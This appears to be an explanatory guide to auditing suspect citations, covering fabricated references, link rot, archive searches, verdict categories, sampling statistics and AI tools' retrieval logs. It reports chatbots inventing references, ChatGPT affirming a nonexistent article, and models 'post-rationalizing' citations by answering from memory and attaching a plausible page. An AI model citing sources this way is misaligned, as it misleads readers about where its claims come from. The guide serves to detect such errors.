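Tay examined one nonexistent article that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, though Tay doubts those dates because the papers come from poor-quality sources. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the article, it answered that the article existed and pointed to a page on another journal's website that only cited the article. The language model in Data School's procedure could make the same mistake and accept an invented work as real.

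*HalluCitation Matters* gives a newer example, a supposed ACL 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts". Google Scholar lists it and at least two papers cite it, but it isn't in the conference proceedings. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024. Many researchers would copy one without noticing. In the *GhostCite* survey, 73% of authors mainly took their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Of all respondents, 41.5% admitted to pasting entries without checking them.

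Databases also spread errors about real works. Sixteen papers in *GhostCite*'s sample cite a well-known paper, AugMix, under the same wrong title. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

A DOI doesn't prove that a work is what the reference claims. Anyone with a free account can upload a document to Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, and get a genuine DOI for it. The researchers in 404 Media's article found 1,655 records there with AI-invented authors, journals that don't exist and false publication dates.

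### Which traces count

To be evidence that a work exists, a trace of it must be older than the suspect reference and independent of it. A trace is independent if whoever recorded it had seen the work itself or had learned of it other than through a chain of references. A publisher's table of contents, a library's printed copy and a review that discusses the work in detail can all qualify.

The Van der Geer article shows why a reference's age alone isn't enough to establish that the work exists. An author who cited it in 2015 could have pointed to hundreds of earlier citations, but they all went back to the same made-up sample. Repeated citations aren't evidence that a work exists if nobody who cited it ever saw it.

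Bienz and colleagues found a case in which independence was harder to judge. A conference paper cited a work that wasn't at the stated location, but a document with the same title was on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. The document had empty figures, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. An auditor should go by the upload date of such documents, because whoever uploads a file can give it any publication date.

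The rule is deliberately strict, and some real works will fail it, so an auditor should treat any work that fails as unproven, not fabricated. Zhao and colleagues use a looser rule that accepts three citations as proof. That makes sense for a cautious estimate across millions of references, but it is a poor basis for judging a single reference.

### Works that exist in only one place

Librarians often deal with these cases first. Some publishers' websites link every reference to the reader's own library. Tay points out that a made-up reference can then appear there as a normal catalogue record, with an option to request the work from another library. Library staff may have to search for a work that doesn't exist.

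Proving that a unique record, such as a letter, council memo or internal report, never existed is much harder than proving it of a journal article. No other library should have a copy, so its absence from other catalogues is almost no evidence that it was fabricated. The archive that supposedly holds it may have catalogued only the box or collection, not each document. Even a careful search may show only that staff did not find the record where it should have been.

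*GhostCite* describes a borderline case, a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that appears only as a citation entry in Google Scholar. The volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records, so the article as cited doesn't exist. But the same group of researchers keeps citing it, and *GhostCite* suggests that they may have had an internal or restricted paper in mind. Naddaf and Quill report similar uncertainty. *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious publications in a sample of more than 4,000, confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65, and found that the suspicious references in 22 were genuine. They couldn't tell for the other 13, partly because some of the references were to regional journals in languages other than English.

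## How to check a suspect reference, step by step

Supporters of the three views disagree about what a dead link shows, but they could all accept the same way of investigating one. The auditor first searches web archives, as supporters of the archive test do, and then looks for the work everywhere else it might be. If that fails, the auditor asks whoever signed the report to produce the source. The quick checks come first, so most references never need the slow ones. The auditor makes an accusation only after everyone who might have the source has had a chance to supply it.

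### The verdicts and the evidence for them

An auditor should decide what evidence each verdict requires before looking at any references, because it is easy to lower the standard of proof after finding careless work earlier in the report.

| Verdict | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| Verified | The link, identifier or printed location leads to the cited work, and the title, authors and date match |
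| Decayed | The link fails in a browser, and a dated copy or an independent record shows that the source existed |
| Real but wrongly described | The auditor can name the work that the reference was meant to cite, and ordinary slips explain every difference |
| Probably fabricated | A search that should have found a real work found nothing, or the supposed author or publisher denies that it exists, and the writer hasn't produced it |
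| Not found | Every search ran to completion without a match, but a real work could have escaped them all |
| Not checked | A search that could have settled the matter failed to run |

Calling a dead link "decayed" is a claim that the source once existed, so it should never be the default. It needs positive evidence, just as a charge of fabrication does.

If the auditor finds the work at a new address but can't show that it was ever at the old one, the reference may have decayed or been mistyped. The source is real either way, and the auditor can correct the link.

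The choice between "probably fabricated" and "not found" depends on how likely the search was to find a real work. The calculation for missing snapshots works for any search. If a journal's contents page omits only one real article in a hundred, a failed search there multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 100. Several failed searches are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones, because indexes often copy from one another and miss the same works.

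Deciding whether a reference is "real but wrongly described" takes some judgement. One survey paper in İlter's audit credited a 2023 *Nature* feature on generative AI to "Jo, A." Two journalists wrote the feature, but the credited name resembles that of its illustrator, Paweł Jońca, so İlter suspects that software picked up the wrong credit. The title led straight to the feature, and one plausible slip explains the error. A changed title and several invented co-authors would take too many slips at once to explain this way. Conferences define fabricated references differently, so an auditor working for one should apply its definition and say so.

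### Step 1: save the reference as it stands

The auditor first saves the whole document and copies out the reference, its full address and the sentence it supports, with the date. This preserves the evidence if the publisher quietly replaces the file. It also protects real sources from errors the auditor introduces, such as the lost spaces that ruined İlter's first audit. Copying from the original file, where it is available, is safer than copying from a PDF.

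If the address contains an obvious fault, the auditor should test it both as printed and with the fault repaired, and record both results. In its 2014 opinion in *BG Group v. Argentina*, the US Supreme Court cited a PDF on a government website with a stray space in the address. The link failed as printed but worked without the space.

The auditor also needs to know when the citation was written, which is usually before the citing document was published. If nobody can supply that date, the auditor can use the document's publication date as the latest possible one.

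### Step 2: test the address with a program, then in a browser

A program can quickly flag the links that need attention, but the auditor should judge them. The auditor uses an ordinary browser to open every link that did not return code 200, then waits a week or two and retries any that failed. This keeps the auditor from mistaking a site that is busy or blocks automated requests for a missing page.

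A person can get further than the automated browser Rao and colleagues used, because a person can pass a robot check. Even a paywalled page usually shows the title, authors and a summary, which is enough to confirm that the article exists.

Links that return success codes also need some checking, because they may lead to error pages. Code 202 means the server has accepted a request but not finished processing it. Rao and colleagues found that every address in their re-test that had returned a 202 was dead, whereas Amani and colleagues counted all codes in the 200s as valid. The auditor can open every link in a short reference list in a few minutes, or a random sample of the apparent successes in a long one.

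### Step 3: search the archives for an older copy

For each dead link, the auditor looks for an archived copy that loaded successfully before the date of the citation, then opens it. The search should cover the Wayback Machine's full index and, through a Memento aggregator, other web archives. The auditor tries the address with and without tracking tags, "www" and a final slash.

Insisting on an older copy guards against excusing an invented address, and the wider search guards against overlooking a copy of a real page.

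If a page has no archived copy, its parent page may have one. An archived list of the council's flood publications from 2021 might include the missing page's title and a link to its exact address. That is good evidence that the page existed, although it doesn't show what it contained.

### Step 4: look for the work apart from its address

Next, the auditor ignores the link and searches for the work itself. The best place to look depends on the type of work.

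| Kind of work | Where to search first | Closest thing to a complete list |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | DOI record, Crossref, OpenAlex | Contents page of the cited issue |
| Conference paper | The same indexes | The published proceedings |
| Book | Library catalogues | The publisher's own list |
| Reported court decision | Free and commercial case databases | The cited page of the printed volume |
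| Web page | The site's own search, the exact title in a search engine | Usually none |
| Letter, memo or internal file | The archive said to hold it | The archive's catalogue, which may list only boxes |

This step keeps the auditor from mistaking real works with dead links for fabrications. It also catches chimeric references, as long as the auditor compares the title, authors, year and place of publication with the record even when the identifier works. Any record the auditor relies on should be older than the suspect reference and independent of it.

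For American court decisions, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes a free service that looks up citations in CourtListener, a database with more than 18 million of them. The service returns a code for each citation. Code 404 means that the citation has a valid form but isn't in the database, 400 means that the service doesn't recognise the series of law reports, and 300 means that the citation fits more than one case. The service looks up only 250 citations per request and marks the rest 429, so a program that treated every code except 200 as a fake would label every citation after the 250th as fake.

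A 404 from this service does not make a case fake either. In LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), the reviewer added a couple of invented citations to an old appellate brief and ran it through a checker that uses CourtListener. The checker caught them but also marked a number of genuine citations as invalid. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations* reports that AI agents are getting better at this work but can't verify decisions they can't access. A person can fill some of those gaps at a law library. Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends printed reporters, as well as Westlaw and Lexis, which visitors can use there without a subscription.

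CourtListener doesn't cover statutes or law journals, so failing to find one there isn't evidence that the reference is fabricated. Before counting a failed search in any index against a reference, the auditor should check that the index contains a few works of the same kind that certainly exist.

### Step 5: ask the people who should know

If the searches fail, the auditor writes first to the work's supposed author or publisher, who has less reason to defend the reference than the person who cited it. For the flood page, that is the council. A reply of "We never published this" is evidence of fabrication, but "we have no record of it" may only mean that the staff who ran the old website have left.

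The auditor then asks whoever signed the report for a copy of the source, or asks where they found it. A neutral request works better than an accusation, since an honest writer may have the file. If the writer offers a correction, the auditor applies the repair test and checks whether the correction identifies the same work or a substitute.

Getting no reply to an inquiry about an obscure web page proves little about whether the page ever existed. The auditor should set a reasonable deadline and, if nobody replies by then, record that and base the verdict on the other evidence.

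### Step 6: give the verdict and say how the auditor reached it

The written verdict lists each search, its date and its result, so someone else can repeat the work or notice a gap. İlter recommends that checking tools do the same instead of returning only a pass or fail. The verdict covers only the reference, not who invented it.

Deciding how to act on the verdict is a separate step. An editor can remove a "not found" reference without suggesting that anyone made it up, but a disciplinary panel should not punish anyone for fabrication based on that verdict.

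### When the page opens but the claim is missing

A working link shows only that a page exists at the address. The auditor still has to check whether the page contains the claim and, if it doesn't, compare the page with a copy from around the date of the citation.

| Copy from the time of citation | Page today | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the claim | Contains the claim | Supported |
| Contains the claim | Lacks the claim | Content drift |
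| Lacks the claim | Contains the claim | Unsupported when cited, though now correct |
| Lacks the claim | Lacks the claim | Unsupported |
| No copy available | Lacks the claim | Undetermined |

Two archived copies of the page, one from before the citation and one from after, are better evidence than one. If the claim is missing from copies made a week before and a week after, the writer or model almost certainly didn't find it there. If the copies are a year apart, the page could have carried the claim for a few months in between. The auditor should look for the specific figure or statement, because that detail can change while the page's subject stays the same.

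*SemLink* (2026) presents an automated test for what it calls semantic drift, in which a link works but the page has changed greatly or has nothing to do with the text around the link. Such tests can find pages worth examining. However, this definition covers both pages that changed after they were cited and citations that were wrong from the start, and only the older copy of a page can show which happened.

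Before concluding that a model misread a source, the auditor should check that the test was fair. Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. This suits the way models usually write, but the citation may have been meant to cover only the last sentence. Their fact check also scored a claim zero whether the cited page contradicted it, the page didn't mention it, or the judge was unsure. An auditor should distinguish these cases, since a contradiction is far more serious than an omission.

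The right source may also be among the answer's other links or its uncited search results. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, the link directly after a claim often failed to support it while another link in the same answer did. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer never cited. In such cases, the model had the evidence but attached the wrong link or none, so the claim may well be true even though the citation is wrong.

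Reasonable people also disagree about whether a page supports a claim. When three people judged 30 of these claims against their cited pages, they agreed with each other 78% of the time, so a second reader is worth having even for a handful of disputed claims.

### Four cases

All four cases here are invented.

For example, a report from March 2026 cites a flood-risk assessment, a PDF on a ministry's website. In December the link returns a 404, both in a program and in a browser. The Wayback Machine's index lists a successful copy from 2023 and, from August 2026, a redirect to the ministry's home page. The auditor ignores the redirect and opens the older copy, which has the right title and gives the cited figure on page 14. The reference is decayed, but the claim has support, and the editor can link to the archived copy.

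**A dead page on a site that blocks archives.** A report cites a local newspaper article from May 2026. The link is dead and no archive has a copy, but the newspaper began blocking the Internet Archive in 2025, so the missing snapshot isn't evidence either way. The auditor searches a library's newspaper database, which covers only some of the paper's online articles, and finds no match. Neither the newspaper's editor nor the report's writer replies. The verdict is "not found". If the reporter later sends the published text with its date, the verdict changes to "decayed". If the editor instead checks the paper's publishing system and finds that no such article ever appeared, it changes to "probably fabricated".

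**A DOI that leads to another work.** A reference to a 2021 article on tidal barriers has a DOI that opens a paper on soil chemistry. If a title search finds the article in the cited journal, with the same authors and a DOI that differs by one digit, the reference is real but wrongly described. If the search finds nothing, the journal's contents page shows a different article on the cited pages, and the writer can't produce the paper, the verdict is "probably fabricated", even though the DOI works.

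A cited page may have changed since the report was written. Suppose a report from June says that a flood barrier cost £48 million and cites the water company's project page, but in December the page gives £61 million. Archived copies from May and July both give £48 million, so the reference is verified and the difference is content drift. The editor should update the figure but has no reason to blame the writer. If the May and July copies had said that the barrier "may cost up to £48 million", the report would have misread the page by presenting an upper estimate as a final cost, regardless of what the page says now.

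### Auditing hundreds of references

Nobody can take every reference in a large collection through all six steps. To estimate how common fabrication is, the auditor draws a random sample from the full list. Picking out suspicious-looking references is a good way to find bad ones, but it can't give the overall fabrication rate.

The sample has to be large if fabrication is rare. At a rate of 1%, an auditor needs 299 references to have a 95% chance of including at least one fabrication. At the 0.14% that İlter found, the auditor needs more than 2,000.

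A program can save time by reducing the number of references people need to check. Suppose it screens 1,000 references and flags 50. People should check all 50, since most flags may be false alarms, and in this example they find that five are fabricated. If the program had flagged thousands, they could check a random sample and estimate how many of the flagged references are fabricated, but they should not accuse anyone based on a flag they had not checked.

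They should also read a sample of the cleared references, because a chimeric reference can pass an automated check and would be missed if they read only the flagged ones. If they read 200 and find one fabrication, the 950 cleared references probably contain about five, which doubles the total to ten. But that estimate rests on a single case, so the true number among the cleared references could plausibly be anywhere from one to 26.

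A second person should judge the same references without seeing the first person's verdicts or the program's flags. Simple agreement between readers is misleading when almost everything is real. If each reader marks 3% of the references as fabricated at random, they will agree on 94% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

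If the two readers agree on 97% of the references, kappa is only about 0.48, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They should then discuss the references they disagree on and mark any they can't settle as unresolved.

### Reporting the rate

The auditor should give the rate with a range that allows for chance. İlter uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small shares. If *p* is the share of fabricated references in the sample, *n* is the size of the sample and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

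[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Suppose an auditor reads 200 references and finds six fabricated, so *p* is 0.03. Then *z*²/2*n* is 0.0096, the part after the ± is 0.0255 and the divisor is 1.0192. The interval runs from (0.0396 − 0.0255)/1.0192 to (0.0396 + 0.0255)/1.0192, or 1.4% to 6.4%.

The Wilson interval is most useful when the auditor finds no fabrications. For zero fabrications in 200 references, it runs from zero to 1.9%. The simplest textbook interval runs from zero to zero, as if the auditor had proved that there were none in the whole collection.

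Unresolved cases should be reported as a range. If another four of the 200 references remain "not found", the fabricated share is between 3%, if all four are real, and 5%, if none are. At 5%, the Wilson interval is 2.7% to 9.0%, so a cautious report would give 3–5%, widening to 1.4–9.0% with sampling error. İlter calculated a range this way for four unresolved references, which would have raised the rate from 0.14% to 0.19% if all were fabricated. That range is narrow because so few cases were unresolved. An audit of web pages may leave a third of its dead links unresolved and would need a wider range.

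The auditor should exclude references marked "not checked" from the calculation but report how many there were and of what kind. If most were web pages, readers can infer little about web pages from the published rate. The auditor should also keep a separate count of failures to extract a reference from the document, as İlter recommends.

Fabrications tend to cluster in a few documents, which makes the true uncertainty even larger. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of references from each document and *ρ* measures how similar references in the same document are, from 0 to 1. If the 200 references included 20 from each of ten reports, and *ρ* were 0.1, they would give only about as much information as 69 independent references. The interval for a rate of 3% would widen to 0.8%–10%. Taking two references from each of 100 reports would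 avoid most of this loss of precision.

Finally, the auditor should keep every server response and archive result. Links continue to break after the audit, and without these records nobody could tell a mistake in the audit from a later change on the web.

### Logs of what the system opened

Most of this work would be unnecessary if AI systems kept a record of their research, as some already can. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, describes a list of every address the search tool retrieved for an answer, which is often longer than the list of citations. With reasoning models, the record also shows each page the model opened. A cited address missing from a complete record came from the user, another tool or the model's memory.

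Developers have to ask for the full list, however, and an older way of connecting to OpenAI's models, called Chat Completions, doesn't offer it.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a more useful record. Each successful fetch returns the address, the text of the page and the time of retrieval, so a developer who saves the result has a dated copy of what the model read. The text can come from a cache, so the page may have changed shortly before the recorded time. For security reasons, the tool opens only addresses that have appeared in the conversation, for example in a search result or a message from the user. It refuses addresses that the model makes up, but the model can still write one in its answer.

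Rao and colleagues suggest going further and letting systems cite only pages they have visited. This would prevent most invented addresses, but it would also exclude real works that the model could cite correctly but can't open.

People who used a chatbot may be able to get their own records. The volunteers in Amani and colleagues' study requested copies of their data under the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and the files included search results and citations. A writer accused of fabrication could do the same. The files differ between companies, and DeepSeek's left out the search queries.

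Neither company's guide requires developers to keep these records or pass them on to readers. The existing rules cover copies of sources and come mostly from law.

### Copies saved at the time of citing

The *Bluebook*, an American legal citation manual, now requires authors to save a permanent copy of all online material they cite. Goodson Law Library's *Bluebook 22d Edition Now Available* (2025) notes that the previous edition only encouraged this. A journal that enforces the rule can answer most questions about a dead link by opening the saved copy.

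The same edition requires anyone who cites generative AI output to save a screenshot of it as a PDF. The title of ABA Journal's *Latest 'Bluebook' has 'bonkers' rule on citing to artificial intelligence* quotes a law professor's opinion of the rule. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) objects that a long conversation fills many screens, and expects many people to ignore the rule. *Yikes! The Bluebook's Generative AI Rule is Flawed* argues that saving the material can also breach a lawyer's duty of confidentiality to a client.

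Only a copy of the cited page shows an auditor that the source existed. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer can show only that the chatbot supplied the reference, which helps to establish who invented it if it is fabricated.

Some courts save copies of the online sources they cite. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*, the Court tries to keep a PDF of this material, much as the Fifth Circuit does. An earlier notice from the Court warned that the copy's date might not match the visit date given in the opinion. A page could change in the weeks before someone copies it, so it is best to save it on the day the writer or the system reads it.

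A log and a dated copy together would show whether the council's flood page existed, what it contained in June and whether the agent opened it, but they would not prove that the agent got the barrier's cost from it. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations in search-based answers were "post-rationalized", meaning the model answered from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match.
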